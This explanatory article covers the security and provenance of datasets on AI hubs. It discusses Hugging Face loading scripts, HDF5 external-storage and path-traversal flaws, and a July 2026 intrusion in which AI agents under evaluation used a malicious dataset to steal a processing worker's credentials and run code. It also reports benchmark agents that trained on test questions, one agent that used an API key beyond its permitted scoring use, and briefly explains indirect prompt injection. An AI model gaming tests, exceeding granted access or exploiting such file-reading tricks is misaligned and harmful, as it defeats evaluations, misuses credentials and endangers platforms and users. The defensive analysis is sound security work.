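# Security and provenance of the datasets that AI platforms and agents take in

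## How datasets enter an AI platform and what can go wrong

In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of examples used to train or test a model, such as sentences, captioned photographs, or maths problems with their answers. Few developers make all of their own datasets. They download ones that strangers have published, and increasingly an AI agent (a language model that plans its own steps and carries them out with tools such as a command line) does this for them. Dataset security deals with the harm that outside data can do to the machines and models that take it in. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who changed it and under what terms others may use it. The two subjects often overlap, because a developer who doesn't know which version of a file went into a model can't trace an attack through that file or reproduce the model's results.

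Much of this data passes through hubs, public sites where anyone with an account can upload. The best known, Hugging Face, reached one million datasets in May 2026, according to AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026). With that many datasets, software has to do most of the checking.

### From upload to model

Hugging Face can store a dataset in a Git repository, which is a folder with a version history. Each saved change, or commit, gets its own identifier, and earlier versions normally remain available. The hub also offers storage buckets, which keep no history, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. A malware scanner checks every file at each commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a file is safe. In November 2026 the security firm JFrog found an account publishing credential-stealing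 files on the hub, and one of the account's uploads drew no warning, as reported in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). That upload posed as a model, but the scanner also checks datasets.

Dataset pages on the hub show a table of the dataset's rows, and Hugging Face has to open the file to draw that table. The software that does this, the dataset viewer, is a dataset-processing service, meaning a hosted service that opens strangers' uploads to convert, preview or index them. As of 2025, according to Hugging Face's *Developer guide*, the hub notified the viewer whenever someone created, changed or deleted a dataset. For a new or changed dataset, the viewer added a job to a queue stored in a database. A worker, the machine or container that carries out one job, then opened the data, worked out the result and saved it in a cache, which was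 a second database. Visitors got their rows from the cache without waiting for a worker to process the file.

Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* lists the jobs that process a dataset. One finds the dataset's subsets and splits (the portions meant for training, testing and so on) and creates another job for each split. Another reads the first 100 rows. The heaviest job downloads the data, converts it to Parquet, a compact table format, and publishes the converted files back to the hub. According to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*, the current version converts the first 5 GB of any dataset that isn't already in Parquet, and a bot notifies the uploader when the conversion finishes.

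By saving a file, a stranger can make a processing worker inside the company open it at a time the stranger chooses, without any visitor clicking on anything. The worker also reads from the queue, writes to the cache, leaves image and audio files in a shared directory and sends Parquet files to the hub, and each of those connections needs some kind of access. Security engineers call the point where untrusted data reaches a program with privileges a trust boundary. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an attacker crossed this boundary in July 2026, when a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing workers.

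The cookery dataset crosses another boundary when somebody uses it. A developer calls a dataset loader, software that fetches a dataset and turns it into rows a program can use. Hugging Face's loader is a Python function called `load_dataset`, and Hugging Face's *Loading methods* gives its steps:

- It finds the most common file format in the repository and picks the matching builder, the piece of code that can read that format.
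- It decides which file belongs to which split, going by file names, folder names or settings in the repository.
- It downloads the files, unless the machine has them already, and stores the contents as typed tables in a cache on disk.
- It returns the rows.

The loader also has a streaming mode, which skips the download and the cache and reads the data over the network on demand. For years, the loader could also run a Python script that came with the dataset.

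The rows then go either to a training run, which adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit them, or to a trained model, which reads them as text while working on a task. By then, the viewer's worker and the developer's loader have both opened the hobbyist's file, on different machines with different privileges.

### Who controls the bytes

The cookery dataset consists of the files themselves. The owner, the hub that stores the files, and anyone who steals the owner's password can control what they contain. The owner can replace a file at any time, and anyone who then requests the dataset by name will get the new version.

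Very large image collections usually can't work this way because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). LAION-5B is a list of five billion image addresses with captions, and the pictures themselves would fill several hundred terabytes. The list's maintainer controls the addresses and captions, but whoever runs each web domain on the day of the download controls the picture. If the domain's holder stops paying for it, anyone can register it and serve a different picture from the old address. Carlini and colleagues showed that a buyer with very little money could have poisoned well-known image datasets this way. Even without an attacker, two teams that download from the same list a year apart will probably train on somewhat different pictures, because sites close and pages move.

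A snapshot is a stored copy of a source as it stood at one time. Wikipedia and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, regularly publish snapshots of themselves. The curator who makes the copy controls its contents from then on, and they don't change, which makes experiments easier to repeat. But anyone who could edit the source just before it was copied could also affect what the snapshot contains. If a vandal changes an article and the curator copies it five minutes later, the snapshot permanently keeps the vandalism, even if a moderator repairs the live article five minutes after that.

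### Harms that need different defences

Opening a dataset can cause a program to run code or expose files that the uploader was never meant to see, even if no model is involved. Some formats allow this by design. Pickle, a common Python format for saving objects, can run arbitrary code when a program loads it, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns. Other formats permit external references, which make the program reading the file open something outside it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites a scan with a tool called MalHug that found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts. Nine is very few relative to the size of the hub, but a scanner counts only what it can recognise, and one successful upload can be enough to cause harm. Platforms should protect the machines that open datasets by using formats that hold only data,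 and workers with no valuable credentials and no access to the rest of the network.

In indirect prompt injection, someone places text in data so that a model reading it treats the text as an instruction. Loaders and malware scanners don't catch this, because the file is valid and the harmful part is ordinary prose. The damage depends on what the model can do. A model that can only summarise will produce a bad summary, while one with access to a mailbox might send the mail elsewhere. Defenders therefore try to keep untrusted text separate from real instructions and to restrict what a model may do after reading it.

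Data poisoning means altering training data to change how the trained model behaves, and its effects may not show until long after the download. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier attacks that achieved certain goals by controlling only 0.001% of an uncurated dataset. In a dataset of a billion examples, that is ten thousand, far too few for anyone to find by reading samples. Isolating the worker that converts datasets does not prevent poisoning, because the worker will convert a poisoned dataset like any other. The defender needs to know who could have changed the data and when, and needs a way to detect whether the bytes have changed since somebody last examined them.

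### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file's bytes that changes if any byte changes, so it can be used to detect changes to a file. SHA-256, a standard method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. For a file that holds only the word "hello", the value begins 2cf24dba, and with a capital H it begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to build two different files with the same SHA-256 value, so files with the same value can be treated as identical.

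Suppose a publisher posts a small table of countries and capitals, together with its hash, and one row gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Anna downloads the table from the hub and Ben gets it from a university mirror. Both compute the hash and get the published value, which tells them that their copies are identical to the publisher's, including the error. If the university had corrected the row to Canberra, Ben's check would have failed even though his file was more accurate. If the publisher had put something in the table that makes a spreadsheet program run a command, the hash would still have matched, and Anna and Ben would have opened a malicious file.

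Publishers can sign their commits with a cryptographic key, but signatures have a similar limit. Hugging Face says they guarantee a file's origin but not its safety.

A revision pin is an instruction to load one exact stored version of a dataset, named by its commit identifier. Without a pin, Hugging Face's loader takes the current version on the dataset's "main" branch, so the same script can return different rows in March and in June. Hugging Face also accepts a tag, which is a human-readable label, but a commit is safer because the owner can move a tag to another version. A pin can't bring back a repository that its owner has deleted. Pinning a list of web addresses fixes the list, but the pictures at those addresses can still change. A storage bucket has no version history to pin.

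According to Hugging Face's *Build and load*, the loader compares the number of splits, the number of examples in each split and the list of downloaded files with what it expects, but does not check SHA-256 hashes by default. If somebody swapped one answer in the cookery dataset for another, all the counts would still match.

### Why agents raise the stakes

A person who wants a dataset will often scroll through some of its rows first, which is a weak check, but agents can work without even that. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model not yet trained for chat, a target test, one graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. The agent had to find its own training data, write the training code and hand in a better model, all without human interaction. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) applies the same set-up to newer models such as Claude Opus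 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside the laboratory, coding agents are becoming a direct source of traffic on the Hugging Face hub, according to *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (news.baeke.info, 2026), which summarises Hugging Face's own mid-year analysis.

One of the target tests, BFCL, measures whether a model can call software functions correctly. Its dataset on Hugging Face has a subset named "train" that contains the test questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used this subset as training data, for three of the four base models. Rank and colleagues class this as reward hacking, meaning that an agent raises its score without doing the task, but they also write that the agent often failed to recognise what the subset was. To that extent it was a provenance failure, because the agent relied on the subset's name without checking its contents. The name was not meant to mislead, but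 an attacker could use a file name to mislead an agent deliberately.

Datasets can also put an agent's credentials at risk. The agents in these experiments could run any shell command, and for some tests they had a key to OpenAI's paid service that they were supposed to use only for scoring. In one run, the agent acknowledged this restriction after about two and a half hours, but at around hour seven, after several failed attempts at training, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could see. No hostile data was involved, but an instruction hidden in a dataset, or code that a dataset manages to run, could also exploit such a key. Ordinary loading carries a milder form of this risk, because `load_dataset` reads the user's saved Hugging Face token from disk when the caller doesn't specify one.

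*From Intent to Improvement* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a free-running agent searches for data, the model that picks a dataset also judges whether it is suitable, often without the licence or training-stage information needed to confirm the choice. The paper's system gives the review to a separate component and records missing fields as unknown. Removing that component lowered the system's search quality by 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1, a large drop. But the component reviews relevance, so it could still accept a poisoned dataset that is relevant. *ANDES* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by having language models write the training examples. It does this for quality, not security, and anyone using the examples has to trust those models instead of unknown publishers.

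One task in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) tests whether an agent does a basic check of a dataset before training on it. The agent has to download the dataset, compare its hash and version with the documentation, and refuse to train if they disagree. The task is rated "easy", and its instructions explicitly tell the agent to make the comparison. The rules in PostTrainBench covered cheating on the test and swapping the model, but let the agents choose their data sources.

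## Hugging Face loading scripts: datasets that ran code on the user's machine

Until July 2025, a dataset on the Hugging Face hub could include a loading script, a Python file with the same name as the dataset's repository. When someone called `load_dataset`, the loader downloaded the script and ran it to build the dataset. Most people who wrote these scripts had ordinary reasons, which is partly why Hugging Face took nearly two years to get rid of the scripts.

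### What a script did

Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script* uses SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, as its example. The SQuAD script first lists the columns and the type of value in each. It then gives the web addresses of the original files, which the loader downloads and unpacks, and assigns each file to a split. Finally, it opens the files and returns the rows. SQuAD's files group questions by paragraph and paragraphs by article, so the script goes through each article and paragraph to produce a table with one question per row.

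The guide recommends a script for files in a format that the loader can't read, or for data that needs complicated preparation. A script could also download from any website, which helped authors who weren't allowed to republish their data. The script for PeerQA, a set of questions about scientific papers, fetched a zip file from a university's server. Its author explained in *Dataset Viewer for dataset with downloadable data*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, that licences kept some of the data off the hub. Storing data elsewhere seems to have been common. A user in *How to tweak a dataset without a loading script?* said that most datasets with a script did so.

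The script ran inside the user's Python program with the user's privileges. It could read or delete any file that the user could, including saved passwords and hub tokens, and it could send what it read to another computer. The loader was designed to run the script, so an attacker didn't need to find a flaw in the loader.

In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) found scripts in 6,578 (3.73%) of the 176,386 datasets they copied from the hub in July 2024. Their MalHug scanner identified nine of the scripts as malicious, or about one in 730. One was written to steal saved passwords and cookies from Chrome. Another sent the user's name, a list of running programs and details of the computer to an outside server. It ran while the loader was still setting up the dataset, so a victim wouldn't have had to view any of the data.

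Malicious scripts are difficult to find automatically because legitimate ones use many of the same functions. One function that security tools often flag appeared 456 times in the loading scripts, and Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of it. MalHug therefore also traced where information went, for example from the system's settings into a network request, and experienced researchers reviewed the results. None of the five other scanners in the comparison examined dataset scripts.

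### From default to removal

Hugging Face also ran the scripts on its own machines. When a dataset had a loading script, the dataset viewer's worker executed it to get the rows, so a stranger could run code on those machines by uploading a dataset.

In October 2023 Hugging Face disabled its viewer for datasets with loading scripts. Dataset authors lost their previews, and kargaranamir (2023), in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, asked a Hugging Face engineer to step in. The company replied in the same thread that it had disabled the viewer "because some people were abusing it", but gave no details. It offered to make exceptions for popular datasets, defined as those with more than 100 likes or downloads. Popularity is a poor test of safety here, because a popular dataset's script can still change.

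The loader on users' machines changed more slowly. Version 2.16.0, from December 2023, added the argument `trust_remote_code`. According to the release notes, Hugging Face's *github huggingface/datasets 2.16.0*, the loader still ran scripts when the user left the argument out, but it displayed a warning. Passing `trust_remote_code=True` suppressed the warning. The same version also avoided running many scripts by fetching a Parquet copy of the dataset if Hugging Face had already made one.

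According to the notes, `trust_remote_code` would become mandatory in the next major release, but Hugging Face made the change earlier, in version 2.20.0 of June 2024, by removing the default value of `True`. From then on, users had to opt in before a script could run. In August 2024, lhoestq (2024), a maintainer of the library, removed more of the instructions for writing scripts in *remove more script docs*. In July 2025, Hugging Face released version 4.0.0, in which `trust_remote_code` stopped working for datasets. The release notes include the line "Remove scripts altogether".

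The opt-in period gave users a choice but little protection. The argument didn't check the script or limit what it could do, and anyone who needed the dataset had an obvious reason to set it to `True`. Many users may also have misunderstood the argument. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* examined about 600 developer discussions, mostly about the argument of the same name in Transformers, a library that loads models. Some developers thought it only gave permission to load metadata, and others confused it with a revision pin. A pin is useful alongside the argument because it ensures that the script a user has read is the one that runs.

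### What Parquet leaves out

Hugging Face recommends replacing loading scripts with Parquet files. A Parquet file holds typed columns of values, so the loader has no Python to run. Version 2.19.0 of the library included a command to convert script-based datasets to Parquet. The conversion still has to run the script, but an author can do this once on their own computer, and everyone else downloads the converted data.

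The table doesn't record how its author made it, so the maintainer of JGLUE, a set of Japanese language tests, wanted to keep the script beside the Parquet files. In *Enabling dataset viewer by coexistence of loading script and parquet files*, Hugging Face advised putting the Parquet files in the repository's main branch and moving the script and original data to a separate branch. This arrangement is good for provenance because a reader can compare the rows with the code that produced them.

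When a licence forbids rehosting, the data can't be uploaded to the hub as Parquet. PeerQA's author uploaded the part that could be, but the viewer stayed off because the repository also contained a script. In March 2025, four months before version 4.0.0 of the `datasets` library ended support for scripts, the author deleted the Parquet files and kept the script. An author in this position can still publish a program for users to download and run themselves. Users would then be running a stranger's code with their own privileges, though a careful user might read it first.

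Datasets that combine tables with other kinds of file are also awkward to convert.

### GAIA stops loading

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 466 questions for AI agents. Answering them can require web browsing, multi-step reasoning and reading attached files. The questions are meant to be simple for people and hard for machines. In 2023, people got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%.

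GAIA's repository contained a loading script, so the benchmark stopped loading for anyone who upgraded to version 4.0.0 of the `datasets` library. NelsonGc reported the failure on GAIA's discussion page in July 2025, in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*. The maintainer, who works at Hugging Face, replied that he had not had time to convert the dataset and still had none, but would welcome a contribution. Hugging Face had removed support for scripts before one of its own staff had converted a well-known benchmark that the company helped create. Conversion is likely to take longer for datasets whose authors have changed jobs or lost interest.

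Another user then contributed a Parquet version. The questions fitted easily into a table, but the attachments include PDFs, images and spreadsheets. According to the contributor, the loader can automatically open the files in a column only if they all have the same declared type, such as images. This is more a limit of the loader than of Parquet, which can store the raw bytes of any file. The contributor suggested leaving the attachments as separate files and keeping a column with each one's location.

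Hugging Face's *GAIA dataset* describes the resulting format, which dates from October 2025. The column names are unchanged, so most existing test programs should still work. But users now download the whole repository, load the table from disk, and combine each row's file path with the name of the download folder. Their own software then has to open the attachment. It should first check that the path stays inside the download folder, because whoever controls the dataset also writes the paths.

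The change also makes it harder to repeat an old test exactly. A revision pin from before October 2025 retrieves the old questions together with the old script, and version 4.0.0 won't load them. Anyone who wants to repeat an agent test needs to record the versions of both the loader and the data.

### Going back to the old version

Users who hit this error were often told to install an older version of the library. In *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, the suggested workaround was to use any version below 4.0.0. A reply in *Cannot load Conll2003*, about a dataset that beginners' tutorials often use, recommended "version 3.6.0 or earlier".

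Downgrading restores the ability to run strangers' code for every dataset the user loads in that installation. In 3.6.0, a script runs only if the user passes `trust_remote_code=True`. In 2.19.0, which "or earlier" also allows, a script can run without it. A user who downgrades to load one harmless benchmark could end up with weaker protection than users had in 2024.

The reply about Conll2003 also mentioned a better option, loading a copy of the dataset that has no script. The user must then trust whoever made the copy, but that person could only falsify the rows. If a script is unavoidable, the user can run it once in a container with no credentials, save the result as Parquet, and load that with the current loader from then on.

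### Whether data-only formats are safe

Removing scripts closed the easiest way for a dataset to run code, but a file without code in it may still be unsafe to open. Two recent studies suggest this, though both are about models, not datasets.

*An Empirical Study* measured how much model sharing still depends on code. It collected records from five hubs and identified about 45,000 repositories with custom code. It then narrowed 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that could run when a user loads the model, and checked those with several automatic tools. The table includes the results from one of these tools, Bandit, which looks for risky patterns in Python.

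| Hub | Model repositories | With custom code | Share of those flagged by Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% |

The last column mostly measures untidy code. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which programmers use to check assumptions and which rarely matter for security. Another tool, Semgrep, reported more serious problems in 4.60% of Hugging Face's custom-code repositories, mostly unsafe ways of reading saved objects. A search for known malware signatures mostly found unusual file formats and checks for virtual machines. The study therefore gives little idea of how many models are malicious, but it does establish that none of the five hubs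 isolates custom code while a model loads.

Models have also been moving toward custom code while datasets have moved away from it. New repositories with custom code on Hugging Face peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, three months before scripts were banned in datasets. New model designs often need new code, whereas most datasets can be stored as tables, so it was much easier for Hugging Face to ban code in datasets than it would be in models.

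In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) studied formats that were supposed to solve this problem. They chose two tools that could restore a complete model and were advertised as loading it safely. Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a "safe mode", and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, offers "secure persistence". Both describe a model's structure in JSON, a plain text format. The researchers examined the source code by hand and found three previously unknown flaws in each library. Each flaw let an attacker run any code through a malicious model file, and the severity ratings ranged from 7.3 to 8.7 out of 10.

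The first Keras flaw was in how the library rebuilds a model, which it does by reading the name of each component from JSON text and looking up the matching Python code. Keras didn't check these names strictly enough, so a file could make it run a function unrelated to neural networks. The developers then allowed only names from trusted modules, most of them Keras's own, but Digregorio and colleagues found that some of Keras's own functions could turn safe mode off. The third flaw was that Keras ignored the safe-mode setting without warning when a user loaded a model in the older HDF5 format.

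Two of the Skops flaws arose because the safety check approved a component based on certain fields in the file, but the loader used another field, or ignored one the check had relied on, when deciding what to run. The third was in a feature that writes a model's documentation, which switched to an unsafe pickle-based loader whenever the file wasn't a real Skops archive.

The developers fixed all six, but Google's security team decided during the process to stop treating Keras's safe mode as a security boundary. It told the researchers that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". Users are also slow to install fixes. After the first fix was released, Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most of the newer ones.

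Users also could not rely on the hub to catch these files. With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their test attacks several weeks after publishing the flaws. The hub labeled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its four scanners could examine that format. It also labeled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" if they contained a certain type of layer.

The word "safe" seems to influence people. Among 53 survey participants who had loaded or shared models, average comfort with loading a stranger's Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the code included `safe_mode=True`, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and personal contacts, but the difference is large.

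These results are compatible with the work of Zhao and colleagues, who classed JSON as safe because it can hold only simple values. JSON text can't do anything by itself, but a program can be written to treat the text as a list of functions to call. The safety of a file therefore depends on what the program reading it is written to do with the contents.

By that standard, Parquet is a big improvement on loading scripts. The loader only has to turn stored values into rows, not look up functions by name or rebuild Python objects. The software that reads Parquet could still have bugs, which neither study looked for. Programs that open other data formats have to do more. For example, an HDF5 file can direct the program reading it to data stored outside the file.

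## HDF5 files that read from outside themselves

HDF5 is a file format for large collections of numbers, mostly scientific measurements. One file can hold many arrays (called "datasets" in HDF5), sorted into groups that work like folders, with labels for units, dates and so on. Climate scientists often use it through netCDF-4, a format built on it. Keras, the neural-network library with the flawed safe mode, uses it to store a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The HDF Group, a non-profit, maintains the format and the software library that most programs use to read it.

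### How a read leaves the file

An HDF5 file can describe an array whose numbers are stored in another file. With this feature, called external raw storage, the HDF5 file holds only a description of the array, such as its size and number type, and the path of the file that holds the bytes. When a program reads the array, the HDF5 library opens the other file and returns its bytes as numbers. The feature dates from HDF5 1.0.0 of November 1998, according to the HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*. It suits a laboratory whose instruments write raw readings to disk, because an analyst can describe the readings in a small HDF5 file without copying them.

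The path can point to any file, not just scientific data. Suppose a stranger publishes an HDF5 file that describes an array of small whole numbers and says the array's data is stored in a file where some servers keep passwords. If such a server reads the array, the library opens the password file and returns each character as a number. The letters "key" come out as 107, 101 and 121, their standard codes, and anyone who sees the numbers can convert them back. Someone who checked the dataset on a laptop without that file would not see the secret and might take the dataset for a broken upload.

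The stranger's file contains no code, so a scanner that looks for malicious code has nothing to find. The server's program reads an array, as it normally does with an HDF5 file.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program that handles requests from people with fewer permissions than it has. It is "confused" when it uses its own permissions to do something the requester isn't allowed to do. In the example, the stranger can't open the password file, but the server's program can, and it does so because the stranger's file contains the path. In July 2026 an attacker used external raw storage in this way to read files from one of Hugging Face's processing workers.

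HDF5 has two other features that read from outside a file. An external link makes an object in another HDF5 file appear to be in this one. A virtual dataset is a single array that the library can assemble from arrays in several other HDF5 files. Both are less useful to an attacker because they can only reach other HDF5 files, not an ordinary text file of passwords. They could still expose unpublished measurements or the weights of a private model.

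### Keras needed three fixes

Keras followed external references when it loaded a model's weights, so an attacker could publish a model that named a file on the victim's computer as the source of some of its weights. The developers' advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-3M4Q-JMJ6-R34Q* (2026), describes tests from October 2025 that logged every file Keras opened. In these tests, Keras read the local files and loaded their bytes into the model as weights.

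The victim loads the model on a private machine, so the attacker then has to get the weights back. The advisory gives two ways this could happen. If the victim lets others use the model, its outputs can reveal some of the weights. For example, a simple neural network layer multiplies its inputs by one set of weights and adds another set, called the bias, so when the inputs are all zero, the output can be the bias. The victim might also save the model again and publish the new copy. Keras would write the secret into that copy as ordinary weights, and the attacker could download it.

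The read went ahead even with `safe_mode=True`, because Keras's safe mode restricts which objects and functions Keras will rebuild from a model file, and loading weights doesn't rebuild any.

Google gave the flaw the number CVE-2026-1669 in the international catalogue of known software vulnerabilities and published it on 11 February 2026. It affected Keras 3.0.0 through 3.13.1, and Google rated its severity 7.1 out of 10, according to *CVE-2026-1669 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation in its assessment on 12 February (GCVE, 2026). The attack works only if someone chooses to load the malicious model.

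Keras's first fix checked the arrays in a model file but didn't test whether an array was a virtual dataset, so a malicious model could still pull in data from other HDF5 files on the victim's machine. NVD's *CVE-2026-12480 Detail* (2026), published on 1 July, describes this second flaw.

A third flaw followed in August. Keras already had helper functions that rejected external links, but its weight-loading function and its file editor didn't use them, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-9335* (2026). The file editor is a tool for examining and changing weight files, so a cautious user might well have chosen it to inspect a suspicious model. Users need at least version 3.12.3 or 3.15.0 to have all three fixes.

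Each time, the developers closed the route that somebody had reported. HDF5 has no single setting that blocks all outside access, so they had to know about every feature that reaches outside a file and check for it everywhere Keras opens an HDF5 file.

### A file name in a table can do the same

This kind of leak can also happen without a file format feature like external raw storage. Hugging Face's `datasets` library can load a folder of images or sound recordings with a metadata table, whose `file_name` column gives the file for each row. The library joined each name to the folder's path without checking the result. An attacker could therefore use path traversal, which means including steps up to a parent folder in the name, to make the library read a file elsewhere on the user's computer.

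According to OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), the library then put the contents of that file into the dataset when the user saved it to disk or pushed it to the hub. A user who loaded a stranger's photographs, removed the blurry ones and published the rest could also have published a private file. The flaw affected versions through 5.0.0, and its record appeared on 24 July 2026. Hugging Face had removed loading scripts from the library a year earlier, but that did not fix this flaw.

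The repair is simpler than for HDF5, where some users chose external storage because it reads other files. Photographs in a published dataset should be inside its folder, so the loader can refuse any path that leads outside it without upsetting many users.

### Whether HDF5 is at fault

The HDF Group objected when a speaker at the Black Hat security conference referred to "the HDF5 vulnerability" in the Hugging Face intrusion. It pointed out that the attacker's files were valid and that the library had read them as documented, with no memory error or code execution. The library runs with the permissions of the program that calls it. The HDF Group therefore placed the fault at the service's trust boundary, where a stranger's file could determine which paths a process with access to secrets would read.

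The label matters because a defender who blames HDF5 will probably update HDF5, which wouldn't close this hole. Hugging Face closed it by changing its own dataset-processing software, according to Heber (2026), a statement by the HDF Group's executive director.

Google's decision to assign the CVE to Keras and not to HDF5 seems to fit this view. *HDF5 Audit Report* (Heber and Pourmal, 2026) also classes the Keras flaw as a failure of the application. But Keras is also a library with no permissions of its own, and it also read the file as the format specifies. If that excuses HDF5, it should excuse Keras too, and the blame would fall on whoever loaded the untrusted model. Google's security team had come close to saying so when it compared loading untrusted models to running untrusted code, yet Google still treated this read as a flaw in Keras.

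A better reason to treat the two libraries differently is that Keras opens the file specifically to load model weights. There is almost no legitimate reason for a weights file to take its numbers from elsewhere on the user's disk, so Keras can block such reads with little disruption. The HDF5 library has no way to distinguish a weights file from a laboratory's index of detector readings, which would stop working if the library blocked them.

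The three rounds of fixes in Keras are still evidence against relying on applications alone to block outside access. Keras's developers were trying to block it and missed two routes. Heber and Pourmal report that the maintainers of h5py, the Python package through which Keras reads HDF5, faced the same difficulty. The maintainers concluded that checking each array was possible but laborious, recommended isolating the program that opens untrusted files, and asked HDF5's developers for a single control covering external storage, external links and virtual datasets.

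The HDF Group accepts some of this. Heber writes that "working as designed" does not resolve the issue, because the format's abilities no longer match what modern services assume about files. The audit also mentions an uninvestigated report that the HDF5 library may open an external file before validating the details of what to read from it. If true, that would be a defect in HDF5 itself, separate from the feature the attacker used.

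The audit gives its only "Critical" rating to services in Hugging Face's former position. It recommends that any service still following such references automatically, with access to sensitive local files, contain the problem within 24 hours of finding it. It assigns no immediate action to the HDF Group, which Heber runs, so it is not an independent judgment of who should act. Still, it is sensible for services to act first, because they can remove credentials from their workers today, while a new control in HDF5 must be designed, released and adopted by other programs before it protects anyone.

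### A stricter way to open files

The HDF Group proposes an untrusted-file profile, a group of settings that a program would select when it opens a file from a stranger. The audit describes four profiles:

- `legacy` and `trusted-fast` would accept old or ambiguous constructions that stricter profiles question.
- `forensic` would be for inspecting a suspicious file, and would warn about such constructions.
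- `untrusted-strict` would reject them. For untrusted files, the audit also recommends denying external files and plugins (extra code that the library loads, for example to decompress data) by default, and limiting how much memory a file can make the program use.

A program that needs outside data could allow it explicitly. The audit recommends accepting only paths inside an approved folder and logging each one.

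The library has to apply these rules when it reads a file. A separate scanner can list the file's external references without following them, but somebody could replace the file between the scan and the read. The audit therefore recommends relying on the scan only if the library reads the same open file or the file can't change, and checking each reference's target again just before the library opens it.

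Denying outside access would break some legitimate work. Synchrotrons, which produce intense X-rays for experiments, often spread their data across many files and machines. Their use of HDF5 on distributed file systems motivated the development of virtual datasets, according to an abstract about the Swedish facility MAX IV in a *book of abstracts* hosted by the German research centre DESY. With a virtual dataset, a scientist might open one small file and see a whole experiment as a single array. A strict profile would block that array until someone approved the folder containing the underlying files.

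If a profile forbids a source file for a virtual dataset, it would be safer for the read to fail with a visible error than to treat the file as missing. HDF5 normally fills the gap left by a missing source file with a placeholder value, so the scientist could get an array partly made of placeholders with no error message.

The HDF Group doesn't yet know how many people would be affected. In its August 2026 post *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, it asked maintainers which workflows need outside references and what a profile should permit. The post had no forum replies in early September, according to the index page *Safety, Security, and Privacy*, but the technical discussion was also open on GitHub.

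Much of the disruption would depend on which profile is the default. If programs must opt in to the strict one, existing laboratory software will keep working, but a developer who has never heard of external storage will remain exposed. If the strict profile is the default for everyone, that developer is protected, but the synchrotron's programs need changes. The HDF Group wants denial by default when files cross a trust boundary. But the library can't determine where a file came from, so the application would have to supply its origin.

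A prototype called H5Policy already implements the four profiles outside the HDF5 library. The HDF Group's *H5Policy × SSP SIG integration* lists five security controls with test evidence recorded against HDF5 2.2.0. They include controls for external links and virtual datasets but not for external raw storage, the feature used against Hugging Face. Developers can't copy the prototype into HDF5 because its GPLv3 licence is incompatible with how HDF5 is distributed. They can reuse its design and, after review, its test files, but they would have to rewrite the enforcement code.

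When the audit came out on 31 August 2026, none of its proposals had been shown to be in place. HDF5 2.2.0, released that summer, added two public functions, both for caching data from cloud storage, according to the HDF Group's *Release Specific Information for HDF5 2.x*. By late November the HDF Group had released version 2.3.0. Its summary in *HDF5 2.3.0 adds concurrent filtering for chunked reads* mentions fixes for 14 vulnerabilities, which are a good reason to upgrade, but doesn't mention an untrusted-file profile. The HDF Group says the US National Science Foundation is funding the project behind the proposal until September 2027.

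## The July 2026 intrusion through Hugging Face's dataset processor

The attack that drew attention to external storage in HDF5 reached Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July 2026. The attacker was a group of AI agents running on OpenAI models, which OpenAI was evaluating on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The agents published a dataset on the hub, and when one of the dataset viewer's workers opened it, the worker returned its own credentials as rows of data. Later that day the agents used a second flaw to run code on the workers. The intrusion had spread well beyond the viewer by the time Hugging Face cut the connection on Monday 13 July.

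### Two flaws in one loader

According to Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), both flaws were in one configuration-driven loader. Such a loader reads settings that come with the dataset to decide which files to open and how, so the uploader has some control over what it does even without a loading script.

The agents began with HDF5 files whose arrays drew their data from files on the worker's own disk. The worker read those files and returned their contents through the public interface that supplies a dataset's first rows. Without yet running any code on the worker, the agents obtained its environment variables (settings a program receives at startup, often including passwords and tokens) and its source code, which would have helped them look for another way in.

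According to OpenAI, on 10 July one of the agents found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub. The agents could therefore publish datasets without accounts of their own, and processing files only from established accounts would give a platform little protection.

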